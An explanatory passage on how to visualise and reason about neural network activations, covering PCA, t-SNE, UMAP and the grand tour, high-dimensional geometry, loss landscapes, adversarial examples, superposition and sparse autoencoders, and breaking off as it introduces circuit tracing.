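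Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. The drawings from the middle of its training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The network still learned to classify about 71 percent of new images correctly, so the resemblance does not mean that training was random. Its first component also held more of the variance than a random walk's, especially late in training, which suggests long stretches of movement in a consistent direction. This extra variance is evidence about training, unlike the smooth curve, which a random walk would also produce.

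### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) in 2008. It is designed to keep each point close to its neighbours and does little to preserve long distances.

1. For each point *i*, give every other point *j* a share of similarity that falls quickly with the distance *d<sub>ij</sub>* between them. The shares add up to 1:

$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

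2. Choose the scale *σ<sub>i</sub>* separately for each point, so that the shares cover roughly a certain number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50.
3. Average the share that *i* gives to *j* and the share that *j* gives to *i*, and divide by the number of points. The result is *p<sub>ij</sub>*.
4. Put all the points on the page and calculate a similarity *q<sub>ij</sub>* for each pair there, proportional to 1/(1 + distance²).
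5. Move the points little by little to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This sum is large when close neighbours are drawn far apart, and much smaller when distant points are drawn close together.

Suppose a point has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and its scale is 1. Their shares are about 81, 18 and 1 percent. If all the distances were ten times as long, the scale would also be ten times as large and the shares would not change, so a tight group and a loose one can look the same. Adding 100 to each of the original squared distances, and keeping the scale at 1, makes the distances 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the shares are again 81, 18 and 1 percent, even though the three neighbours are now almost equally far away.

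*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows that t-SNE drawings can hide differences in size between groups of points. In one example, one group was ten times as spread out as the other, but t-SNE drew them at about the same size. The original points were already two-dimensional, so t-SNE caused this distortion without removing any dimensions.

Gaps between groups can be equally misleading. In another test with three groups, one pair was five times as far apart as another pair. With 50 points in each group, a perplexity of 50 showed this difference, but at lower values all three groups looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each group, none of the perplexities tried gave a good result. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 random points from a 100-dimensional space at a perplexity of 2, the points appeared to form dramatic clusters.

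Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used the second trick from the example, adding the same amount to every squared distance, to prove a stronger result. They measured how separate the groups in a dataset are with the silhouette score. For each point, this compares the average distance *a* to its own group with the average distance *b* to the nearest other group:

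$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they are barely separated. For any dataset with groups, another dataset exists that produces exactly the same t-SNE drawings but has an average score a tenth as large, or even a thousandth. Bergam and colleagues built such a counterpart for a dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its drawing was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

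There is a reasonable defence of t-SNE. The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so each cell still has the same nearest neighbours. Noise in many dimensions also tends to add a similar amount to every squared distance, so a method that ignores this amount may be removing noise rather than inventing groups, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) also proved, in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, that t-SNE can recover well-separated groups. But the impostors show that clear groups in a drawing don't guarantee well-separated groups in the original data.

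t-SNE is also a poor way to look for unusual points. The shares of even the most isolated point must add up to 1, so it always has neighbours to be drawn near. In financial data on 5,050 users, 50 of whom had committed fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the rest, while PCA kept them mostly separate.

Adding a single point to a dataset can make a t-SNE drawing hide groups that really exist. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points that formed two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one at the average of all 400. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE drawing. The PCA drawing hardly changed.

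### UMAP

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP), from 2018, also works with neighbours. The program links each point to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, often 15. The link to the nearest neighbour has a strength of 1, however far away that neighbour is, and links to more distant neighbours are weaker, on a scale that varies from point to point. If a link's strength is 0.6 when calculated from one point and 0.5 from the other, the program combines them as 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. It then arranges the points on the page by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart.

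According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP is faster than t-SNE, can handle much larger datasets and arguably preserves more of the overall arrangement. It also loses much of the same information, because its scale adjusts to each point's surroundings. In preliminary experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP drew separate groups for both the real blood cells and the impostor, although some groups changed places. Adding one point distorted the drawing less than with t-SNE, but adding several could still change the shapes of groups considerably. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) gives no guarantee that UMAP drawings are faithful and recommends testing anything learned from them by experiment.

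### The grand tour

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP each produce a still picture, while the grand tour, from 1985, is an animation. A program slowly rotates the cloud of data points in all its dimensions and draws its two-dimensional projection as it turns. A viewer who watched for long enough would see the data from almost every angle.

Li and colleagues used it to watch a digit classifier learn. The classifier's error fell steadily, except for two odd drops after the 14th and 21st passes through the training images. It had learned eight of the digits early, but began to recognise 1s only at the 14th pass and 7s only at the 21st. A suitable projection of the output layer makes this easy to see, because the 1s suddenly move to their own corner while most other points stay put.

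The same event was hard to spot in t-SNE and UMAP drawings. Those methods place each point according to all the others, so a change in one digit moves all the points. The drawings kept changing noticeably from one pass to the next even after the network had begun to stabilise.

Users of the tour can also drag the corners that represent the classes. In a clothing classifier, this showed that images of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay mostly along the edges of a triangle, so the network usually split its confidence between two of the three classes. Images of pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, so the network often split its confidence among all three. A point halfway between two corners represents equal confidence in those two classes, because the projection preserves midpoints.

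The tour's main drawback is that viewers have to remember and combine many projections, because it shows only one at a time. A typical random projection onto two dimensions shrinks distances to about √(2/*n*) of their length in *n* dimensions, which is 45 percent for ten output neurons but only 5 percent for 784 pixels. The output layer is also unusually easy to read because each of its dimensions has a name. For larger layers, Li and colleagues suggest first reducing the activations to a moderate number of dimensions with a method like UMAP and then touring the result, although this would bring back some of UMAP's distortions.

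### The elephant in biology

The fiercest argument about these drawings comes from biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells and draw the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest in the drawing. Typically, fewer than 14 of the 30 were the same.

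Chari and Pachter then trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on preserving the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. They concluded that the shapes in such drawings are arbitrary and that the drawings do more harm than good when researchers explore data.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) repeated the comparison and got the same results, but objected that both measures are based on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve. They added two measures based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours.

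| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on the page that were also neighbours in the original data | 15–40% | under 5% |
| Cells whose type matched the type predicted from their neighbours on the page | over 90% | under 62% |

Both sides can be right about neighbours, because a cell's neighbours in the drawing are mostly not its true nearest neighbours but are usually cells of the same type. A biologist can use the drawing to guess a cell's type, but not to find the cell most similar to it.

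Lause and colleagues also report that t-SNE and UMAP gave much higher silhouette scores than the original data, and suggest that the original distances may not be worth preserving. These scores are weaker evidence, since Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can show strongly separated groups regardless of how separated they were in the original data. The drawings also separated the groups in simulated data, where the researchers knew the true types, which is a better argument.

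The reply addresses only the elephant, not another of Chari and Pachter's examples, in which they merged two sets of pancreas cells by two methods. Both methods mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but in the UMAP drawings one seemed to have worked and the other seemed to have failed. A researcher who chose between the methods by looking at the drawings would have had no good reason for the choice. Both sides agree that the drawings distort distances and that nobody should use positions on the page for further calculations. They disagree about whether the drawings help researchers come up with ideas to test by other means.

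### What the method adds to the picture

Offert (2017) argues in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that any picture of a network's internal state is already an interpretation. Such states have no counterpart in everyday life, so someone has to translate them into something a viewer can see. Choosing a method of dimensionality reduction is one such translation.

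To show what activates a neuron, a program adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Without restrictions, the result often looks like noise, so researchers require the image to resemble a natural photograph. Some of what the viewer recognises then comes from that requirement rather than from the neuron.

Offert's main example is a set of images Gabriel Goh made for a Yahoo network that detects pornography. The images the network rated least pornographic showed hills and streams. Landscapes aren't part of the idea "not pornographic", but Goh thought the training data probably included them as examples of harmless pictures. Offert recommends showing many images instead of a single one that appears to represent the network's state.

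The argument shows that every picture involves choices, but it doesn't show that all choices are equally bad. PCA follows a simple rule, to keep as much variance as possible, and anyone can calculate how much variance is missing. It is much harder to trace why t-SNE put a particular point where it did. Goh's landscapes, though useless as a picture of the concept, probably revealed something true about the network's training.

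Readers may not notice the choices behind a drawing that seems easy to read. In the user study *Model Literacy* (2026), people who understood a method better also tended to read its drawings more accurately, with a correlation of 0.65 for PCA and 0.45 for t-SNE. Three participants understood t-SNE well but read its drawings badly, and one understood it badly but read its drawings well. Understanding t-SNE therefore seems to protect less against misreading its drawings than understanding PCA does, though a difference of this size between two correlations is only suggestive.

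### Checks before trusting a drawing

Each conclusion that a reader might draw needs its own check.

| What the drawing seems to show | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The activations form separate groups | Change the perplexity or number of neighbours, repeat the run, and draw random data |
| One group is more varied than another | Compare the average distances within each group in the original space |
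| Two groups are closely related | Compare the distances between groups in the original space |
| There are no unusual points | List the points farthest from their nearest neighbours in the original space |
| Training followed a smooth path | Apply PCA to a random walk with the same number of steps |

The easiest way to check a drawing is to change the settings. Wattenberg and colleagues drew a knotted loop with t-SNE five times at a perplexity of 2, and the loop came out broken in three of the drawings. At a perplexity of 50, all five drawings looked the same. But drawings that match across repeated runs can still be unreliable if every run uses the same unsuitable setting. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a program that flags doubtful drawings and searches for better settings. For one set of brain cells, it raised the perplexity from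 30 to 450.

Running a method on random data shows what it produces when there is no structure to find. Machado dos Reis (2026), in *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, notes that methods tend to produce recognisable patterns, sometimes regardless of the data. For the digit classifier, a researcher can take the table of activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and shuffle each column separately. This keeps each neuron's values but removes the relationships between neurons. If the shuffled table still gives separate groups with the same settings, the groups come from the method or from single neurons and are not evidence of how neurons work together.

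The distortion is also worth measuring directly. One simple measure is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours on the page that are also among its ten nearest in the original space. Among 5,000 points, chance alone would give about 0.2 percent, so even 20 percent shows that the drawing has kept some real information. But an average can hide a badly distorted region, so the software described in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* shows where a drawing stretches or tears neighbourhoods apart. A bad score is a good reason to reject a drawing, but Machado dos Reis found that even good scores on the standard measures cannot fully establish that a drawing shows real patterns.

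The last check is to test the pattern in the drawing against the data itself. Suppose the 7s seem to form two groups, and the images suggest that one group has a bar through the stem. A researcher can sort new images of 7s by hand into those with and without a bar, then test whether the 16 activation values separate the two kinds. Running a clustering program on the old activations would be a weaker test. Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the clustering and drawing programs the same list of neighbours, so the two may agree even when both are wrong.

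## Reasoning about high-dimensional spaces without a picture

A drawing can show only a few of the 784 dimensions of a digit image, but people can reason correctly about all of them without picturing the space, as mathematicians routinely do. Anyone who explains a neural network needs some of the mathematicians' methods, because intuition from three dimensions can feel reliable and still be wrong. Such intuition has misled researchers about how networks train and why they fail.

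### A ball that is nearly all skin

Suppose someone peels a solid ball, removing the outer 1 percent of its radius. What remains is 0.99 times as wide in every direction. In three dimensions it has 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97 percent, of the original volume, so the peel holds 3 percent. As the University of Houston's *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* explains, the same argument works for any shape in any number of dimensions *n*, with one factor for each dimension:

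$$\text{share of the volume in the peel} = 1 - 0.99^n$$

The outer shell of a ball, with a thickness of 1 percent of the radius, holds 15 percent of the ball's volume in 16 dimensions, 99.96 percent in 784 and over 99.99 percent in 1,000. *Counterintuitive properties of high-dimensional spaces* compares a high-dimensional ball to an orange with most of its mass in the skin.

The algebra proves the result, but many readers will still find it strange. Probability can make it easier to accept, as the mathematician Terence Tao suggested in an answer reproduced in *Intuitive crutches for higher dimensional thinking* (임은천, 2015). Tao treats a point in many dimensions as the results of many random trials. The thin shell then follows from the law of large numbers, by which the average of many random results is rarely far from its expected value.

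If each coordinate of a point in a 1,000-dimensional cube is chosen at random between −1 and 1, its square is 1/3 on average. The squares therefore add up to about 333, and the point is about √333, or 18.3, from the centre. About 95 percent of such points are between 17.7 and 18.8 away. A point near the centre would need almost all of its coordinates to be small, which is about as likely as getting heads on nearly all of a thousand coin tosses. Almost all of the cube's volume is therefore far outside the ball of radius 1, even though that ball touches every face of the cube, according to lecture slides from UMass.

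These results assume that points are spread evenly, or that their coordinates are independent, which is not true of digit images. They still give a reason to be careful with averages. It is quite possible that no image of a 3 has an activation anywhere near the average for all images of a 3, so an explainer who describes that average as a typical 3 may be wrong.

### Directions that are nearly perpendicular

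Geometers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. To find its typical size for two random directions, rotate the axes until the first direction is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the second direction. That direction has length 1, so the squares of its *n* coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each square must be 1/*n* on average, and the typical size of the cosine is

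$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions has a typical size of 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.036 in 784 and 0.01 in 10,000, where the typical angle is within about half a degree of 90°. This leaves room for a network to store many features in nearly perpendicular directions.

The formula also helps readers interpret reports about activations. Suppose two activations in 10,000 dimensions have a cosine of 0.1. That is ten times the typical size for random directions, even though two arrows in a room with the same cosine would seem unrelated. But real activations are not random, and if they all share a large common part, every pair will have a high cosine, so a better comparison for the 0.1 is the cosines between activations for unrelated inputs.

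Nobody can picture 10,000 arrows nearly at right angles to one another, but people can picture a few at a time. In Web of Stories' *Andrew Gleason's help to me as a student*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky recalls a student asking a professor how to think about *n*-dimensional spaces. The professor said to think of a particular *n*. When Minsky asked the mathematician Andrew Gleason, Gleason gave six or seven answers. One was to think of a bundle of arrows and remember that each is at right angles to all the others. Another was to treat any space as the surface of something solid, then ask what that solid is, and repeat. Minsky could imagine three of these arrows at once and didn't mind being unable to add a fourth. Each partial image is small enough to hold in mind, and a person can switch to another when the first doesn't help.

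Geometers also work from partial images. Thinking 3D's *Visualisation in Modern Geometry* describes diagrams that serve as blueprints for shapes nobody can see. The simplest example starts with a line segment as the blueprint. Attaching a circle to every point of the segment makes a tube, and shrinking the circles at the two ends to single points makes the surface of a sphere. A similar construction turns a three-dimensional solid into a six-dimensional shape. *Visualizing in 5 dimensions* uses time instead, replaying a short three-dimensional film with a small change each time. Time within the film represents the fourth dimension, and the changes between showings represent the fifth. This method would quickly become unmanageable with more dimensions.

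### The sphere that outgrows its box

Four circles of radius 1 fit in the corners of a square with sides of 4. Each touches its neighbours, and the gap in the middle has room for a circle of radius 0.41. In three dimensions, eight spheres fit into the corners of a cube in the same way, and the sphere in the middle has a radius of 0.73. In *n* dimensions, the centre of each corner sphere is √*n* from the centre of the cube, because each of its coordinates is 1 or −1. The corner sphere's radius covers 1 of that distance, so the inner sphere has a radius of √*n* − 1.

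| Dimensions | Corner spheres | Radius of the inner sphere | Distance from the centre to a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 512 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.16 | 2 |
| 100 | about 10<sup>30</sup> | 9 | 2 |

In four dimensions, the inner sphere is as large as the corner spheres. It touches the faces of the cube in nine dimensions and sticks out in ten or more. Above about 1,200 dimensions, it has more volume than the cube.

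Strange Horizons calls analogy with one lower dimension the most effective aid to thinking about a fourth, and refers to *Flatland*, a novel about two-dimensional beings. Here analogy helps set up the problem, since the square shows what to put in the corners and which distance to calculate. But someone who saw only the first two rows of the table would probably expect the inner sphere to stay inside. Calculating several cases and finding the formula is safer than extending a mental picture.

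In the 3Blue1Brown video *Thinking Visually About Higher Dimensions*, Grant Sanderson tries to make the result feel natural by drawing one slider for each coordinate, so that a point in ten dimensions is a setting of ten sliders. He calls the square of each slider's distance from zero its "real estate". The total real estate is the square of the point's distance from the centre, so on a sphere of radius 1 the sliders share one unit. Moving a slider from 1 to 0.9 frees 0.19 units, which is enough to move another from 0 to about 0.44. A movement of a given size therefore changes a slider's real estate less near zero than farther out.

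In ten dimensions, the corner sphere centred at (1, 1, …, 1) comes closest to the centre of the cube at a point where all ten sliders are equally far from 1. The squares of those ten distances add up to 1, so each slider is √0.1 = 0.32 away from 1, at 0.68. Its squared distance from zero is 0.68² = 0.47, and the total for all ten sliders is about 4.7. The inner sphere touches the corner sphere at this point, so the total is 4.7 everywhere on the inner sphere's surface. When nine sliders are at zero, the tenth can therefore reach √4.7, or about 2.16, which is past the face of the cube at 2.

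*Higher Dimensional Spheres are not spiky* disputes the misleading joke that high-dimensional spheres must be spiky. Every point on such a sphere is still the same distance from its centre, and every two-dimensional slice through the centre is a circle. The cube changes more as the number of dimensions *n* grows, since its corners move out to a distance of 2√*n* from the centre while its faces stay at 2.

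Sliders also have limits. *High-Dimensional Spaces Are Counterintuitive, Part One* (2005) introduced a similar idea, then abandoned it as too mathematical and not geometric enough. Sanderson concedes that the viewer is like a bug on the surface, aware of one point and the movements possible from it. Sliders work well here because all ten do the same thing, so "ten sliders at 0.68" can be remembered as a single chunk. The 16 values in an activation of the digit classifier are usually all different, and drawing them as sliders does not make them easier to remember.

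### The hollow that was probably a mountain pass

Intuition from three dimensions misled people about how networks learn. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe training as a walk downhill, in small steps, through a landscape where each point is one setting of all the weights and the height is the network's error. On real hills, such a walk may end in a small hollow far above the deepest valley. The hollow is a local minimum, a point where no small change reduces the error. In the late 1990s, when most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks, many thought that training would get trapped in poor local minima.

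A walker on hills can move in two dimensions, but training the digit classifier involves moving in 13,002, one for each parameter. At a flat spot, the ground may curve up or down in each independent direction, and the spot is a local minimum only if it curves up in all of them. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, regardless of the others, the chance of all curving up would be 1 in 4 with two directions and 1 in 10<sup>3,914</sup> with 13,002. Nearly all flat spots would then be saddle points, which curve up in some directions and down in others, like a mountain pass. *Charged Point Normalization* (2016) gives a version of this argument but cautions that it is not conclusive, because nobody knows how the curvatures in different directions depend on one another.

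*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) draws on a result from physics. In random landscapes with many dimensions, the higher a flat spot is, the larger the share of directions that lead down from it, so almost all true local minima are nearly as low as the lowest point. Dauphin and colleagues found the same pattern among flat spots in the landscape of a small network trained on shrunken images. They also pointed out that saddle points lie on plateaus, where training can slow down so much that it seems to have reached a local minimum. A stall in training was therefore weak evidence that it had reached one.

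In 2015, LeCun and colleagues wrote that poor local minima were rarely a problem in large networks. It was less certain that the theory explained this, and *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) called it an appealing conjecture. Huang and Deng (2026) still say in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that nobody has verified the theory's assumptions for practical networks. Related proofs cover only simplified networks and one measure of error. Deep networks can also have saddle points that are harder to leave because they have no downward curvature to follow.

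Researchers now pay more attention to how good solutions are connected. Suppose we take two copies of the digit classifier and, in one of them, swap two neurons in the first hidden layer along with all their weights. The copies give the same answers but are different points in parameter space. Halfway along the straight line between them, both neurons have the average of the two original sets of weights, so they do the same thing and the network loses whatever distinguished them. A plot of the error along this line could show a high ridge between two valleys.

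A ridge that runs all the way across a flat map blocks every route to the other side, but with thousands of dimensions there is often a way around. Huang and Deng describe many experiments that found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the error stayed close to zero. They also cite a proof that, for sufficiently large networks of a common type and any given error level, all the settings with an error below that level form one connected region. *Model Merging* (2026) concludes more cautiously that many apparent minima are not isolated in practice.

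*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) notes that the proofs that every local minimum is as good as the best one depend on assumptions, and that some practical problems do have poor local minima. The old picture of poor local minima was wrong mainly as a general description of large networks.

### Where the cat stops being a cat

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After a change too small to see, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

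Such examples are surprising partly because of the drawing people use to explain classifiers. It shows a cluster of cats and a cluster of dogs on a flat page, separated by a line called the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *We Are Seduced by Our Low-Dimensional Metaphors*, says this drawing makes the space look almost fully covered, with perhaps a small doubtful spot in the middle. He prefers to imagine cats as a string winding through a million dimensions, where a small step off the string in any direction leads to unknown territory.

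*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes people's surprise at adversarial examples to living in three dimensions, where they never see hundreds of small effects add up to a large one. For example, a neuron in the first layer of the digit classifier might have 784 weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative. If the pixels have room to change, raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowering the others by 0.05 adds only 0.005 per pixel to the neuron's sum, but 3.92 in total. If the sum was −2, the neuron's value rises from 0.12 to 0.87.

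Random changes to the pixels have much less effect than carefully chosen changes of the same size. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.05, the sum typically changes by only 0.14, which is 28 times less. The difference is a factor of √784, or 28, because a random direction in a space of 784 pixels is nearly perpendicular to the neuron's weights. A network can therefore be reliable with random noise and still fail on a carefully chosen change.

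High dimension does not fully explain adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argued that they occur when the decision boundary lies close to the data. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) illustrated this with two-dimensional images. Many straight lines separate the two classes equally well, but some pass much closer to the images than others. The two explanations are compatible. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.05 moves an image by 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, which changes the answer only if the boundary is within that distance.

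In a high-dimensional space, a classifier can be wrong on very few points and still have an error close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a result of this kind in *Adversarial Spheres*, for any model on a simple artificial dataset. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and a classifier is wrong only on a cap at the north pole that covers 1 percent of the surface. In three dimensions, a point on the equator is 78° from the cap. In 10,000 dimensions, a random point is typically only 0.01 above or below the equator. The cap therefore starts at a height of about 0.023, or 1.3° from the equator, and nearly all points are close to it. Among error regions of the same size, a cap is the farthest from other points on average. Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the result does not give their distance from the nearest error.

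Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, called the usual two-dimensional drawing of a classifier's decision boundary "highly misleading" and proposed another picture. Natural images occupy a thin sheet with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In a simulation with a flat sheet in three dimensions, the boundary lay almost along the sheet, with shallow dimples that put each cluster on the correct side. People expect it to cross the sheet like a wall between the cats and the dogs. When the boundary lies along the sheet, the shortest way across it leads off the sheet at right angles. This would explain why, in one of their examples, the change that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole looks like faint noise rather than guacamole.

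Ian Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, dismissed as a myth another picture, in which adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets. He mentioned a network that classified about 70 percent of random noise as horses. This shows that misclassified inputs fill much of the space, but not that they are close to real photographs.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary near 100 small photographs. For each one, a program looked for the smallest change that altered the network's answer, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until it had 50 directions. In an ordinarily trained network, even the 50th change was hard to see. In random mixtures of these directions, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as more directions were included, which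 contradicts the idea that altered answers occur only in isolated pockets. The measurements leave out mixtures that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values, which could be up to 60 percent of the mixtures for this network.

The images have 3,072 dimensions, so 50 directions span only a small part of the space. A random change has only about √(50/3,072), or 13 percent, of its length in that part, which is consistent with random noise having little effect.

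The 50 directions also show a weakness of the dimpled-sheet drawing. Someone who walks at right angles to the shortest route to a flat wall never reaches it. With ten possible answers, nine flat walls could surround an image, which would give at most nine such directions in which a wall is nearby. The boundary must therefore bend around the image in ways that a three-dimensional drawing cannot show.

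### When a flat drawing is enough

A flat drawing can be exact if the question involves only two directions. Any two directions define a plane, and a cross-section along that plane keeps every distance and angle within it, unlike a projection such as a PCA drawing. Paiton and colleagues drew cross-sections through an image, using one of the 50 directions and the direction of the farthest boundary point they had found. A reader can measure the distance from the image to the boundary on these drawings with a ruler.

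Even in ten dimensions, a flat drawing can show whether the central sphere sticks out of the cube, because only the directions towards a face and towards a corner matter. The horizontal axis shows the first coordinate, and the vertical axis shows distance along the direction in which the other nine coordinates are equal. The cube's cross-section is then a rectangle 4 wide and 12 high, because nine coordinates of 2 put its top edge at √(9 × 2²) = 6. Four of the corner spheres appear as circles of radius 1, centred one unit to the left or right of the middle and three units above or below it. The central circle that just touches them has a radius of √(1² + 3²) − 1 ≈ 2.16, so it crosses the long sides of the rectangle, which are only 2 units from the middle.

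A solid model or a perspective drawing can also show three directions exactly. But some questions that seem to involve only two directions involve every direction in the space. A two-dimensional cross-section can show how far an image can move in two chosen directions before the network's answer changes, but not whether a closer adversarial example exists in some other direction. Similarly, a plot along the straight line between two trained networks accurately shows the error for every mixture of their weights on that line, but a researcher has to search the other dimensions to find out whether a low-error path connects them.

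## Dividing a network into parts that can be read separately

A person can understand a long computer program by reading a few lines at a time, without picturing everything it might do. Many researchers hope to read neural networks the same way. If each part involves only a few numbers and makes sense by itself, the reader never has to picture the whole space or hold all of it in mind.

### Olah's argument

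In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah argued that finding such parts may be the central task in understanding a network. Olah first notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Nobody can therefore understand the digit classifier by checking what it does with every possible image.

Realistic images vary in a huge number of ways. For example, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side. Olah therefore came to doubt an idea he once favoured, which was to study only realistic inputs and leave out the static that makes up most possible images.

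A program can be much shorter than a list of everything it does, which is why people can take apart software they did not write. A network's parameters likewise describe its behavior compactly. But a reader cannot understand the instruction "y = x + 5" without knowing what x and y stand for, or a weight without knowing what the activations it connects represent. Those activations are points in a space with many dimensions, so they are also hard to understand as a whole. Programmers avoid this problem by dividing a computer's memory into variables with separate meanings. Olah concluded that researchers must likewise divide activations into pieces that a person can understand independently.

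Suppose a function has 100 inputs, each either on or off. There are 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Now suppose the function consists of 20 independent parts with five inputs each. Each part has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 cases, which makes 640 in total. At ten seconds per case, a person could read them all in under two hours. They wouldn't have to remember every case either. For example, a part that switches on when at least three of its inputs are on can be remembered as a single chunk, "majority vote".

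How much it helps to divide a function into parts depends on how the function combines them. If there are 20 parts and the function only counts how many are on, one more sentence completes the explanation. If it can respond differently to every pattern of on and off parts, the reader has about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) more cases to check.

Olah's argument shows what understanding a whole network would require, but not that trained networks have suitable parts. It is also compatible with more modest aims, such as studying tiny networks or a large network's behavior near a single input. Olah did not expect explanations to be short, because he thought understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large computer program.

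### Why neurons often fail as parts

Neurons would be the most convenient parts, because they are easy to list. Some respond to one recognisable thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons in older text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

Many other neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three subjects a text might be about. It could use three directions at 120° to one another: (1, 0) for recipes, (−0.5, 0.87) for chess and (−0.5, −0.87) for tax law. To read a subject from the activation, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that subject's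 direction, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero.

| Subjects in the text | First neuron | Second neuron | Reading for recipes | Reading for chess | Reading for tax law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes and chess | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when a text has only one subject. When it has two, each reads at half strength, and when it has all three, the readings cancel out. But if each subject independently appears in 1 percent of texts, only about 3 texts in 10,000 have more than one, so the network loses little by storing three features in two neurons. Larger layers do even better because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

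Anyone who tries to interpret the individual neurons is at a disadvantage. The first neuron's activation rises for recipes and falls for both chess and tax law, so a person who studied that neuron alone might spend a long time looking for what chess and tax law have in common.

### Looking for readable directions

If features are directions that share neurons, researchers have to find those directions. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that describes each activation *x* as a sum of directions from a long list:

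$$x \approx z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_cd_c$$

Each *d* is a direction, and each *z* is the strength of its direction, which cannot be negative. The list usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines training as minimizing the squared distance between *x* and the sum, plus a penalty for using many directions at once.

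In the example, the activation for chess is exactly one unit of the chess direction. Without that direction on the list, the sum would need at least two others, such as one that lowers the first neuron and one that raises the second. The penalty therefore favours a list that includes the chess direction, even though nobody has labelled any text as about chess.

Once the autoencoder has found directions, a person or another language model has to look at what activates each one and propose a label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critical examination of the method, lists some features that the AI company Anthropic found in one of its models in 2024, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise.

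### Tracing one output

A list of features does not explain how a model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for drawing attribution graphs, which show how features combine to produce one output of a language model.

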